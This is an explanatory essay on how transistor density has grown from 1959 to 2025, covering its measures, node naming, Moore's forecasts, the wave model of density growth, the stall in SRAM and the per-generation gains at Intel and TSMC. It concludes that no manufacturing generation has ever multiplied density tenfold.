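# Has transistor density ever leapt by orders of magnitude? The historical record, its causes and its meaning for AI forecasts

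## What is transistor density, and what would count as a leap?

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit area of a computer chip, usually stated in millions per square millimetre. A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, and the voltage on a third, the gate, controls whether it can flow. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a newcomer's guide to the industry's plans, compares a chip to a city in which the transistors are doors and the wires are roads between them. A handful of transistors makes a logic gate, a circuit that computes a simple function such as "not both of these", and billions make a processor. The chip is a small rectangle of silicon with the transistors on its surface and a dozen or more layers of metal wiring above them.

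Manufacturers make many chips at once. They use light to print circuit patterns (a technique called lithography) onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cut the wafer into separate chips. A generation, or node, is one step in a manufacturer's sequence of production processes. Each brings new equipment, new design rules and usually smaller transistors, and the manufacturer sells it under a name such as "5 nm", where nm stands for nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. The cost of a wafer depends mostly on the number and difficulty of the processing steps, and much less on the number of transistors. If a new generation puts twice as many transistors on a wafer and the wafer costs less than twice as much, each transistor becomes cheaper, which is how closer packing made computing cheap over several decades.

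Density also matters to AI forecasters because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Richard Jones's Soft Machines essay *Moore's Law, past and future* calls computing power "the material basis of the AI boom". If hardware improves in small, regular steps, forecasters can extrapolate computing power with some confidence. But a sudden jump in hardware could produce a sudden jump in AI, perhaps with little warning.

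### Count, density, cost and speed

Accounts of progress in chips often confuse four quantities: the number of transistors on a chip, the number per unit of area (density), the cost of each transistor, and the speed of computation. Moore's law, the forecast of regular doubling, was originally about the number of transistors on a chip. But Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) introduces a chart of transistors per chip as showing "transistor density".

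When chip size changes, transistor count and density change by different proportions. Suppose a chip of 100 square millimetres carries 10 billion transistors, a density of 100 million per square millimetre. If the manufacturer uses the same process to make a chip of 200 square millimetres with 20 billion transistors, the count doubles, but the density is still 100 million per square millimetre and the transistors are no smaller. Density would double only if all 20 billion transistors fit on the original 100 square millimetres.

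Burg and Ausubel's *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021) found that chip area doubled every 8.3 years in data on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. Because chips grew, the number of transistors per chip overstates miniaturisation. According to *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore (not Gordon Moore of Moore's law), the linear dimensions of a transistor shrank about a thousandfold between 1971 and roughly 2020, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about 15-million-fold. Shrinking both length and width a thousandfold increases density a millionfold, so the remaining factor of about 15 must have come from elsewhere, presumably larger chips and tighter layouts.

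Cost per transistor usually falls as density rises, but it can also increase. In early 2025, a rumour put the price of a "2 nm" wafer from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, at $30,000. In *IEDM 2025*, Scotten Jones (2025), a TechInsights analyst unrelated to the essayist above, estimated that "3 nm" wafers sold for less than $20,000 and that the new process was about 1.15 times as dense. On those numbers, a transistor would have become about 30% more expensive even though density rose. Jones doubted the rumour and expected a lower price. Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, also affects the cost per transistor, because buyers pay for the failed chips too.

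Speed is even less closely tied to density. Until the mid-2000s, according to Soft Machines, smaller transistors were also faster, but this relation, known as Dennard scaling, broke down because chips could not shed the heat. Nvidia's H100, a processor on which companies trained many large AI models, owes only a fraction of its advantage over earlier generations to smaller transistors, and much of the rest to more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic. A big rise in the speed of AI chips is therefore poor evidence of a big rise in density, and vice versa.

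### Three ways to measure density

The most direct measure of transistor density is a real chip's transistor count divided by its area. Apple's A14, a phone processor and the first chip on TSMC's "5 nm" process, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, an independent analyst's study, calculates its density as 134 million per square millimetre. But the result depends on the design as well as the process. The H100, made on a process from the same "5 nm" family, averages only about 92 million. Designers who want speed choose larger cells that drive more current, which lowers the density.

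To get round this, manufacturers can state the density of a standard mix of logic cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a processor. Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, urged every chipmaker to do so by the same formula. Mark Bohr, then a senior process engineer at Intel, picked two common cells. One is the two-input NAND gate, with four transistors. The other is the scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit and helps engineers test the chip. The formula is:

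density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND cell ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

The weights reflect the proportion of very small and very large cells in typical designs. Angstronomics applied the formula to TSMC's "5 nm" process, using electron-microscope images of a later Apple chip. The images show cells 210 nm tall and transistor gates that repeat every 51 nm. A NAND cell is three gate intervals wide, which gives 124 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics assumed that the flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 intervals wide, which gives 157 million. The weighted result is 137.6 million, close to the A14's average density.

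A third measure is based on the finest pattern that the process can print, rather than on finished circuits. The gate pitch is the smallest repeat distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and the metal pitch is the smallest repeat distance between neighbouring wires. Samuel Moore explains that their product is a good estimate of the minimum area a transistor could occupy, and that every later step of design adds to it. For TSMC's "5 nm" process the pitches are 51 nm and 28 nm, so the minimum footprint is 1,428 square nanometres. A square millimetre has room for 700 million such footprints, but no logic circuit comes near that density. The NAND cell described above is three gate pitches wide and seven and a half metal pitches tall, so its four transistors occupy more than 22 footprints. The product is useful for comparing one generation with the next, though Bohr objected that it leaves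 out cell design. If engineers make cells shorter at the same pitches, real density rises but the product does not change.

Most processors also carry a large amount of SRAM, fast on-chip memory made of cells that usually have six transistors each. These cells form a regular grid and so pack much more tightly than logic, which is why Bohr wanted manufacturers to report SRAM separately. Even a separate SRAM figure depends on whether it covers only the cells or the whole memory array. Jones calculates that in TSMC's "7 nm" process, the cells fill only about two thirds of the array, and supporting circuits take up the rest.

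The table gives the results for what is, give or take a variant, a single manufacturing process.

| TSMC's "5 nm" process | Millions of transistors per mm² | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One transistor per minimum footprint | about 700 | arithmetic from pitches in Angstronomics |
| SRAM array | 286 | Moore |
| Press estimates from TSMC's advertised gain | 171 | Angstronomics |
| Standard mix of logic cells | 137.6 | Angstronomics |
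| Apple A14, whole chip | 134 | Angstronomics |
| Nvidia H100, whole chip | about 92 | Angstronomics |

Journalists and analysts arrived at the figure of 171 million, which circulated for years, by multiplying the density of TSMC's "7 nm" process by 1.8, the improvement TSMC had advertised. But TSMC had derived that ratio from trial layouts of one processor core, for which a manufacturer can trade speed against area and choose which two points to compare. Density rose 1.52-fold by Bohr's formula and about 1.6-fold by the pitch product. Manufacturers' figures also vary with what they include. For N2P, a version of its "2 nm" process, TSMC states 1.2 times the logic density of an earlier "3 nm" process but only 1.15 times the chip density, because memory and analogue circuits shrink less than logic does.

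### Why "2 nm" is only a label

Through the 1970s and 1980s, a process generation was named after a dimension on the chip: the length of a transistor's gate, which was about the same as half the metal pitch. Each generation cut that length by roughly 30%. Shrinking both the length and width of a rectangle by 30% leaves about half its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so density doubles. The later names 90, 65, 45 and 32 nanometres follow the same 30% steps.

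The link began to weaken in the mid-1990s, when manufacturers shortened gates faster than they shrank anything else. Transistors in the "130 nm" generation had 70 nm gates, Samuel Moore reports. Later, gates became longer than the names implied. Those of "7 nm" transistors are 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*. EDACafe (2020) quotes the engineers who write the IEEE's roadmap for the industry, who complained that a node had come to mean 70% "of whatever the name of the node of the previous generation was". They calculated that the "5 nm" chips of 2020 belonged to an 18 nm generation by the old definition.

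No feature of the transistor layout repeats at anything like 2 nm in the "2 nm" generation, which TSMC brought into volume production in 2025. The gate pitch is 48 nm and the metal pitch 22 nm in the roadmap of imec, a Belgian research institute that works with all the large chipmakers, according to Always Be Curious. The names also don't reliably rank processes. Intel's "10 nm" process is denser than TSMC's "7 nm", with about 100 million transistors per square millimetre on Bohr's formula against about 91 million. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives a gate pitch of 50 nm for Intel's 18A, whose name suggests 1.8 nm. TSMC's "3 nm" has a smaller gate pitch, 45 nm. No common standard fixes the pitches, so "2 nm" from three manufacturers can mean three different sets of dimensions, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*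 points out.

Anyone who reads node names as lengths will overestimate progress. Actually shrinking features from 3 nm to 2 nm would multiply density by 2.25, a gain several times larger than TSMC claims for the step. Better numbers are not always available. Jones notes that TSMC's technical paper on its "2 nm" process disclosed no pitches. For the newest generations, outsiders rely on estimates until someone cuts a chip open and measures it.

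### The arithmetic of a leap

A leap means at least a hundredfold rise in density from one manufacturing generation to the next. A tenfold threshold gives a weaker test. A generation is a production process, so a record-breaking laboratory device does not count until a manufacturer can make chips with it.

A hundredfold rise in density takes about 6.6 doublings. If an ordinary generation doubles density, as the industry long aimed to do, a hundredfold leap would achieve in one generation what normally takes between six and seven. At two years per generation, that is about 13 years of progress.

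The geometry is just as demanding. On a flat chip, density rises with the square of the reduction in length, so a hundredfold gain requires every length to shrink tenfold, including those of the gates, the wires and the gaps between them. The requirements below start from imec's dimensions for the "2 nm" generation.

| Rise in density | Doublings | Each length shrinks to | 48 nm gate pitch becomes | 22 nm metal pitch becomes |
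|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 71% | 34 nm | 16 nm |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 32% | 15 nm | 7 nm |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 10% | 4.8 nm | 2.2 nm |

The restriction to flat chips matters because transistors can in principle be stacked, and a count per square millimetre then includes every layer. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the IEEE roadmap, has proposed describing each process by its gate pitch, its metal pitch and its number of layers, or tiers. Samuel Moore notes that a second tier might nearly double density in one step, without any shrinking. A leap by stacking alone would take about a hundred tiers. Four tiers with every length cut to a fifth would also give a hundredfold increase (4 × 25).

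The comparison must also use the same measure for both generations. For TSMC's "5 nm" process, the highest density figure in the earlier table is more than seven times the lowest. Someone who used a whole-chip average for one generation and a minimum footprint for the next could combine that difference with an ordinary 1.5-fold gain and get an apparent elevenfold increase. That would pass the weaker test even though the manufacturing process had improved no more than usual.

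## How fast has transistor density grown since 1959?

Transistor density doubled about 28 times between 1959 and 2020, a rise of a little over eight orders of magnitude. The doubling time averaged 26 months. It was about 17 months until the early 1970s, then about 33 months over the next four decades. Since 2020, logic density has grown at a rate that would double it in four to six years, and on-chip memory has barely become denser.

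### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of the early Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the forecast that became Moore's law. It concerned the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explained that adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, because they all share one piece of silicon and one package. Beyond a certain number, each component costs more, because a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect and a smaller share of chips work. Moore reported that the number with the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. He expected this growth to continue for at least ten years, reaching about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

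Moore based his forecast on only five data points. According to EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*, they were all Fairchild products: a single transistor from 1959, a logic gate with 7 components from 1962, and circuits with about 18, 34 and 58 components from the next three years. The increase from 7 to 58 is about three doublings, or one per year. The components included resistors and diodes as well as transistors. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he later called the forecast a "lucky guess".

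In his 1965 paper, Moore discussed density only to check whether 65,000 components would fit on a chip. He concluded that they would, without shrinking them. At the tolerances they already used, manufacturers could place a transistor every two thousandths of an inch, or a quarter of a million per square inch (about 390 per square millimetre), provided that the wiring ran in layers above the components and took no room from them. This was a good estimate, since density in Burg and Ausubel's data levels off at about 350 transistors per square millimetre in the mid-1970s.

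Moore returned to the subject ten years later, by then at Intel, which he had co-founded. If complexity had doubled every year, the most complex chips of 1975 should have had about 65,000 times as many components as the single transistor of 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from:

65,000 ≈ 20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverness)

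Chip area had grown about 20-fold. Circuit lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and Moore estimated from the trend in line width and spacing that this had raised density about 32-fold. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness". Engineers had learned to cover the chip with components instead of isolation barriers and wiring, and to make each component as small as the process allowed. Density alone therefore rose about 3,200-fold in 16 years, doubling every 16 months.

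Moore thought there was little space left to save through cleverness of this kind. His newest example, a memory chip of 16,384 bits, needed no electrical contacts inside its array and was already close to the greatest practical density. He expected such cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. He forecast that the number of components per chip would soon double only every two years.

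Moore's figures also imply a forecast for density, though he did not state one. Finer lines had contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, in 16 years, which is one doubling every 38 months. Forty years at this pace gives 12.5 doublings, and the remaining factor of four from cleverness adds two more, for a total of 14.5. Burg and Ausubel's measured doubling time of 33 months from 1973 to 2013 also gives 14.5. The exact match is luck, since Moore was looking only about ten years ahead and the pace of shrinking later changed. But his breakdown explains why density growth slowed so sharply in the 1970s. Cleverness, the largest source of growth, had nearly run out, so almost all further growth had to come from shrinking.

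Neither of Moore's papers contains the popular figure of 18 months. Moore attributed it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who combined a two-year doubling in complexity with faster transistors to estimate how quickly computer performance would double.

### The densest chip of each year, 1959–2013

Burg and Ausubel's study is the longest analysis of density itself. They collected transistor counts and chip areas for Fairchild's early circuits and Intel's later processors. They kept only the densest product of each year because records of less dense early chips are scarce, and because products from older processes would have hidden what the newest factories could do. The series ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014.

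They found that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months later, close to Moore's two forecasts. Density doubled more slowly, every 17 months from 1959 to about 1972 and every 33 months from 1973. The gap is expected because chips also grew. If the count doubles every 25 months and the area every 8.3 years, density must double about every 33 months.

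The two growth rates describe the series only roughly. All the data since 1999 lie well above the fitted line, so the errors are not random scatter. Burg and Ausubel therefore tried a model in which density grows in waves, each of which starts fast and then levels off:

density in year t = sum over all waves of K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

Each wave follows a logistic, an S-shaped curve that technology forecasters often use for products that improve quickly and then mature. K is the density at which growth levels off, r is the initial growth rate and τ is the year in which the wave reaches half of K. The time a wave takes to go from 10% to 90% of K is 4.4 ÷ r.

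Burg and Ausubel compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra adjustable number, so lower is better. The model with two growth rates scored −26, a model with two waves −40 and a model with six waves −46. From these scores they concluded that density had not grown exponentially. In their account, it rose "at least tenfold within approximately six years" in each wave, then hardly grew for at least three years.

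The table gives the size of each wave, calculated from the levels that Burg and Ausubel fitted.

| Midpoint of wave | Years from 10% to 90% | Level reached, transistors per mm² | Rise over the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | – |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19-fold |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8-fold |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11-fold |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 560,000 to 680,000 | 18- to 22-fold |
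| 2008 | 9.5 | 8.9 million | 13- to 16-fold |

The wave centred on 1980 falls short of tenfold. Two of the levels need a correction or a range, because the printed values lie outside their own confidence intervals. The paper gives the logarithm of the level as 5.83 for the 1999 wave, with an interval of 5.7 to 5.8, and as 9.95 for the last wave, with an interval of 6.9 to 7.0. The 9.95 is almost certainly a misprint for 6.95, since the two-wave model ends at 7.0. It would otherwise mean nearly 9 billion transistors per square millimetre by about 2013, which is 13,000 times the previous level and far beyond any process in production today.

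Even if all six waves are real, none is a leap. Tenfold growth in six years is a doubling every 22 months, which is fast but within the industry's usual range. The steepest wave in the fitted curve, centred on 1999, has a growth rate of about 0.9 a year, which limits the curve to a rise of about 2.5-fold in any one year or sixfold in any two. Burg and Ausubel report a small fitting error for the six-wave model, so the data probably don't contain a much larger jump.

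### Are the waves real?

The size of the waves is weak evidence that they exist. Burg and Ausubel's growth phases last nine years on average, and density that doubles steadily every 33 months rises 9.7-fold in nine years. Dividing a steady trend into nine-year periods would therefore also produce steps of about tenfold. Evidence for the waves has to show that growth within each period is uneven, with a fast rise followed by a plateau.

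Some of that unevenness comes from how the data were sampled. A series of yearly records drawn mostly from one company rises only when that company launches a denser product, and is flat in between. If Intel's engineers improved their process steadily but the company released a new one every three years, the record would be flat for two years and double in the third.

Burg and Ausubel's algorithm made plateaus easier to find because it looked for a steep rise followed by several nearly flat years and gave preference to steady states. Their six-wave model had 18 adjustable numbers to fit at most 55 yearly values. AICc penalises the model for those 18 numbers, but not for the earlier search for places to put the waves. It also assumes that errors in different years are independent, which is doubtful because the record density often carries over from one year to the next. The only model without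 waves that they tested was a line with a single bend. A line with three or four bends, or steady growth with random year-to-year variation, might have fitted as well.

Changes in chip design can also look like changes in manufacturing. Burg and Ausubel link one wave of density growth to Intel's 80486 processor of 1989, which brought 8 kilobytes of fast memory onto the chip. At six transistors per bit, that memory has about 390,000 transistors. Adding such tightly packed memory raises a chip's average density even if no transistor shrinks.

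Soft Machines plots an independent series, the minimum transistor footprint for each generation since 1994, which does not depend on what designers put on the chip. From 1994 to 2002 the footprint shrank at a steady exponential rate, with density doubling every 2.2 years, and from then until 2009 the pace slowed slightly. Burg and Ausubel's model has density nearly level in the early 2000s, between the waves centred on 1999 and 2008, but the footprint data contain no such pause. That plateau probably reflects Intel's products more than the limits of manufacturing.

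The slower swings are more credible. Density rose 11-fold between the midpoints of the waves in 1980 and 1991, compared with 16-fold at a steady 33-month doubling. It rose 18- to 22-fold between 1991 and 1999, compared with less than 8-fold at the steady rate. So growth was slower than average in the 1980s and much faster in the 1990s. The footprint series supports the finding of faster growth in the 1990s, since its doubling time of 2.2 years (26 months) is also much shorter than the long-run average. That faster growth would also explain why every point since 1999 lies above the line.

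Density therefore grew faster in some decades than in others, but the evidence for regular bursts and pauses is thin. This matters for forecasting because Burg and Ausubel wrote in 2021 that the next growth impulse was "due", and that density might level off for good after one or two more. If the waves are partly a product of the method, there is no good reason to expect the next one on schedule.

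### From 2013 to 2026

The apparent new wave of growth after 2013 is partly real and partly the result of comparing different kinds of chips. Burg and Ausubel's data end in 2013 at about 9 million transistors per square millimetre. Apple's A14, made by TSMC in 2020, has 134 million per square millimetre. That is a 15-fold rise in seven years, or a doubling every 21 or 22 months. But the comparison switches from Intel to TSMC, and from processors built for speed to a phone chip whose designers favoured small cells, which accounts for some of the rise.

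Figures for individual chips need checking too. Apple's M1, a laptop processor from the same year and process as the A14, has 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres. That is about 133 million per square millimetre, almost the same as the A14, but some sources give the M1's density as 227 million.

Analysts disagree about when the slowdown began. Burg and Ausubel saw a marked deceleration from 2000, but their fitted levels give this less support than their text suggests. Between the tops of the last two waves, in about 2001 and 2013, density doubled every 34 to 36 months, which was slow compared with the 1990s but barely slower than the 33-month average since 1973. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, put the current doubling time at more than three years and proposed that the logarithm of density rises in proportion to x ÷ ln x, where x is the number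 of years since 1943. Under this formula, growth slows gradually but never stops.

Zhang's curve slows too little to match his own account. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula gives a doubling time of about 2.3 years in 2022, not the more than three years he describes. A single smooth curve seems to fit the history poorly. The footprint series suggests a later and sharper slowdown. After 2009, a new transistor design, with the channel standing up from the silicon as a fin, kept miniaturisation going for about another decade, and it levelled off markedly only with the "2 nm" generation.

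The pitches quoted earlier show the same thing. Based on imec's dimensions, the minimum footprint shrank from 1,428 square nanometres in TSMC's "5 nm" process of 2020 to 1,056 in the "2 nm" generation of 2025. The number of footprints that fit in a given area therefore rose by only 35% in five years. At that rate, doubling would take more than eleven years.

Logic density improved more than that, because engineers also made the cells shorter. All About Industries reports that TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, estimates the logic density of TSMC's "2 nm" process at about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's equivalent. These figures describe processes, not finished chips. Angstronomics measured 137.6 million for TSMC's "5 nm" process, so the TechInsights estimate implies a 2.3-fold gain and a doubling time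 of 4.2 years. Some of that gain may reflect a difference in method, because TechInsights worked from conference papers and Angstronomics from images of a real chip.

TSMC's own claims imply slower growth. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* reports that the company advertised 1.6 times the logic density for one version of its "3 nm" process over "5 nm". Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports a further 15% gain in chip density for "2 nm". Together these gains multiply density by 1.84, a doubling every 5.7 years. Manufacturers tend to advertise favourable figures, so the true doubling time for logic is more likely to be near six years than four.

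### The stall in on-chip memory

SRAM density growth slowed earlier than logic density growth, and by much more. TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* dates the start of SRAM's lag behind logic to 2018. Logic designers could still make cells shorter by removing fins from the transistors, an option SRAM designers did not have.

By 2022 the SRAM memory cell had almost stopped shrinking. In TSMC's "5 nm" process a cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres. The first version of "3 nm" cut this to 0.0199, a reduction of about 5%, and the second version went back to 0.021. Logic density was still improving roughly on its historical trend, but WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) said that SRAM scaling appeared to have "completely collapsed".

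Memory density rose again at "2 nm", but the improvement came from the supporting circuits around the memory cells. TSMC announced a memory with 38.1 megabits per square millimetre in 2025, up from about 32 in the earlier processes. Intel reached the same density with its 18A process, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025). Both companies use a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, the size TSMC had reached in 2020. About 47.6 million cells of that size would fit on a square millimetre with nothing else there, so cells filled about 70% of the memory's area in the older processes and fill 80% or slightly more in the new one.

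Before TSMC published its design, Tom's Hardware gave a smaller area for the "2 nm" cell, about 0.0175 square micrometres. Scaling the old cell in proportion to the rise in memory density gives the same number (0.021 × 31.8 ÷ 38.1), so Tom's Hardware appears to have inferred it by assuming that the supporting circuits would take the same share of the area as before. TSMC's own figure should take precedence.

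As a result, memory has lost most of its old density advantage over logic. Counting only the cells, memory still has 286 million transistors per square millimetre, which was about twice the density of logic in the "5 nm" generation. In the "2 nm" generation, logic has nearly caught up if one applies TSMC's advertised gains to the Angstronomics measurement, which gives about 250 million, and has overtaken memory by the TechInsights estimate of 313 million.

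The stall in SRAM density also limits density gains for whole chips, especially those with a large share of memory. If a processor that is half logic and half SRAM by area moves to a process with 1.6 times the logic density and the same SRAM density, the logic shrinks to 31% of the original chip area while the SRAM stays at 50%. The same transistors then occupy 81% of the original area, so the chip's overall density rises by only 23%.

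### Doubling times by period

The rows below use different measures, so a difference between two rows does not always mean the pace changed. The safest comparisons are of the yearly records before and after 1973 and of the minimum footprint before 2002 and after 2020, because each pair uses the same measure. Progress slowed in both cases, by a factor of about five for the footprint. The estimates for 2020 to 2025 rest on only two or three generations, so a single good or bad one could shift them considerably.

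| Period | Measure of density | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1975 | Most complex chips | 16 months | arithmetic from Gordon Moore's 1975 factors |
| 1959–1972 | Densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year | 17 months | Burg and Ausubel |
| 1973–2013 | Densest Intel chip of each year | 33 months | Burg and Ausubel |
| 1994–2002 | Minimum transistor footprint | 26 months | Soft Machines |
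| 2001–2013 | Top of one fitted wave to top of the next | 34–36 months | arithmetic from Burg and Ausubel |
| 2020–2025 | TSMC logic, "5 nm" to "2 nm" | 4–6 years | arithmetic from Angstronomics, All About Industries and Tom's Hardware |
| 2020–2025 | Minimum transistor footprint, "5 nm" to "2 nm" | 11–12 years | arithmetic from Angstronomics and Always Be Curious |
| 2020–2025 | SRAM with its supporting circuits | about 20 years or more | arithmetic from Tom's Hardware and TSMC |
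| 2020–2025 | SRAM cell alone | no gain | Tom's Hardware and TSMC |

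## Has any single generation multiplied density by ten or more?

No manufacturer has documented a generation that multiplied density by ten or more. The largest published gain is about 2.7-fold, which Intel has claimed for both its "14 nm" and "10 nm" processes. The "10 nm" process reached volume production about three years late. TSMC's largest gain since its "16 nm" process was about twofold.

### Gains from one generation to the next

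Intel has published the longest series of comparable densities, using Bohr's formula for a standard mix of logic cells, but in two versions that disagree. Kaizad Mistry, then one of the heads of Intel's process development, gave densities for five processes in *10 nm technology leadership*, presented at a company event in March 2017. At a conference in late 2018, Intel presented revised figures that go back to 2004, and AnandTech's *Intel's 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* lists them. The table gives densities in millions of transistors per square millimetre, and each gain is relative to the previous process in the same version.

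| Intel process | Year | Density, 2017 version | Gain | Density, 2018 version | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | – | – | 1.45 | – | AnandTech |
| 65 nm | 2006 | – | – | 2.08 | 1.4 | AnandTech |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 3.3 | – | 3.33 | 1.6 | Mistry; AnandTech |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 7.11 | 2.1 | Mistry; AnandTech |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 15.3 | 2.1 | 16.5 | 2.3 | Mistry; AnandTech |
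| 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 44.67 | 2.7 | Mistry; AnandTech |
| 10 nm | 2019 | 100.8 | 2.7 | 100.76 | 2.3 | Mistry; AnandTech |
| 18A | 2025 | – | – | about 238 (outside estimate) | 2.4 over several generations | All About Industries |

The last row covers more than one generation because Intel released other processes between 10 nm and 18A, including Intel 4. Unless one of them was less dense than its predecessor, none can have increased density more than 2.4-fold. In early 2019 AnandTech expected Intel's next process to reach 237 million transistors per square millimetre by 2023. TechInsights now estimates almost exactly that density for 18A, which came out two years after that date.

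The gains for 65 nm and 45 nm look low, and another source gives higher ones. Sarangi and Baas (2021), in *DeepScaleTool*, fitted curves to Intel's published data on circuit area and found an 8.3-fold reduction from 130 nm to 45 nm, an average of about 2.0-fold for each of the three generations. In AnandTech's list, density rises only 2.3-fold over the 65 nm and 45 nm generations combined. Even if the 90 nm process accounted for all the rest of the 8.3-fold reduction, its gain would be 3.6-fold.

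For TSMC, the most consistent measure is the minimum transistor footprint, which is gate pitch multiplied by metal pitch. AnandTech gives the pitches down to 7 nm. The last two rows use the dimensions from Angstronomics and imec quoted earlier.

| TSMC process | Year | Minimum footprint, nm² | Footprints per mm², millions | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 2015 | 5,760 | 174 | – | AnandTech |
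| 10 nm | 2017 | 2,904 | 344 | 2.0 | AnandTech |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2,160 | 463 | 1.3 | AnandTech |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 1,428 | 700 | 1.5 | Angstronomics |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 1,056 | 947 | 1.35 over two generations | Always Be Curious |

TSMC itself claimed larger gains in logic density than some of these. According to *Intel Corporation Details 10 Nanometer Technology* (2017), TSMC advertised a 1.63-fold improvement from 10 nm to 7 nm. It later advertised a 1.6-fold improvement from 5 nm to 3 nm. Based on the pitches AnandTech reported, Samsung, the third large manufacturer, increased density about 1.5-fold from 14 nm to 10 nm and again from 10 nm to 7 nm.

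Memory cells show a similar pattern. The six-transistor cell of Intel's 65 nm process occupies 0.57 square micrometres, according to an Intel press release. The smallest cell at 10 nm occupies 0.0312 square micrometres, according to Mistry. Cell density therefore rose 18-fold over five generations, or about 1.8-fold per generation.

### How large was the largest step?

Whether 14 nm or 10 nm holds the record depends on which density is used for 14 nm. Mistry used 37.5 million. The 2018 version lists 44.67 million for the original 14 nm process and 37.22 million for 14 nm++, a later variant whose design rules Intel relaxed to reach higher clock speeds. The increase to 10 nm is 2.7-fold from the relaxed variant but only 2.3-fold from the original process, in which case 14 nm has the larger gain.

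Intel claimed a 2.7-fold gain for both its 14 nm and 10 nm processes, and Design & Reuse's *Intel Technology and Manufacturing Day in China* reproduces the claim from September 2017. Sarangi and Baas cite a paper by Bohr and his Intel colleague Ian Young, in which each process cut the area of a logic circuit to 0.37 of its previous size (1 ÷ 0.37 = 2.7). Two such steps would multiply density by 7.3. But from 22 nm to 10 nm, Intel's densities rose 6.6-fold in the 2017 version and 6.1-fold in the 2018 version, so by Bohr's formula at most one of the steps can have been that large. By any of these figures, Intel's two largest consecutive generations, which took seven years, together multiplied density by less than ten.

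The choice of measure matters even more than the choice of baseline. The table gives seven ratios for the single step from 14 nm to 10 nm.

| Measure | 14 nm | 10 nm | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density, 2017 version | 37.5 million per mm² | 100.8 million per mm² | 2.7 | Mistry |
| Area of one processor design | 17.7 mm² | 7.6 mm² | 2.3 | Mistry |
| Logic density, 2018 version | 44.67 million per mm² | 100.76 million per mm² | 2.3 | AnandTech |
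| Gate pitch × cell height | 27,930 nm² | 14,688 nm² | 1.9 | arithmetic from Mistry |
| Gate pitch × smallest metal pitch | 3,640 nm² | 1,944 nm² | 1.9 | arithmetic from Mistry |
| SRAM cell | about 0.050 µm² | about 0.031 µm² | 1.6 | James |
| Gate pitch × metal pitch of the next wiring layers | 3,640 nm² | 2,376 nm² | 1.5 | AnandTech |

Mistry's breakdown of the gain explains most of the differences. The gate pitch shrank from 70 to 54 nm and the height of the logic cells from 399 to 272 nm. Together these cut cell area to 0.53 of its former size, roughly the industry's usual halving. Two changes to the cell layout saved roughly another 20% and 10%. The combined result is 0.53 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.38, close to the 0.37 that Intel claimed. The pitch products leave out both layout changes, so they give a smaller gain.

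The SRAM cell has its own layout, so it presumably benefited little from changes to logic cells. Its smaller gain also limits how much a complete chip can shrink. Mistry calculated that a processor design occupying 100 square millimetres at 45 nm would need 7.6 square millimetres at 10 nm, a 13-fold reduction over four generations, with the logic shrinking faster than the memory and external connections.

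Intel's density figure for 10 nm is well supported. WikiChip's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* recalculated it from cell dimensions and got 102.9 million transistors per square millimetre, within about 2% of Intel's figure. But the figure applies only to the most compact of three cell types. AnandTech gives 81 million for a larger type and 67 million for the largest, which designers use where a circuit has to be fast. A circuit built entirely from the largest cells would be only 1.5 times as dense as one built from the most compact cells of the original 14 nm process.

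### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel deliberately made this step larger than usual. Printing the finest patterns had come to require several passes per layer, which made wafers more expensive, and new generations were arriving more than two years apart. Mistry argued that each generation therefore had to more than double density. Otherwise, cost per transistor would fall, and density would rise, more slowly than before. Intel called this approach "hyper scaling". A 2.7-fold gain three years after 14 nm would have kept density doubling about every 25 months.

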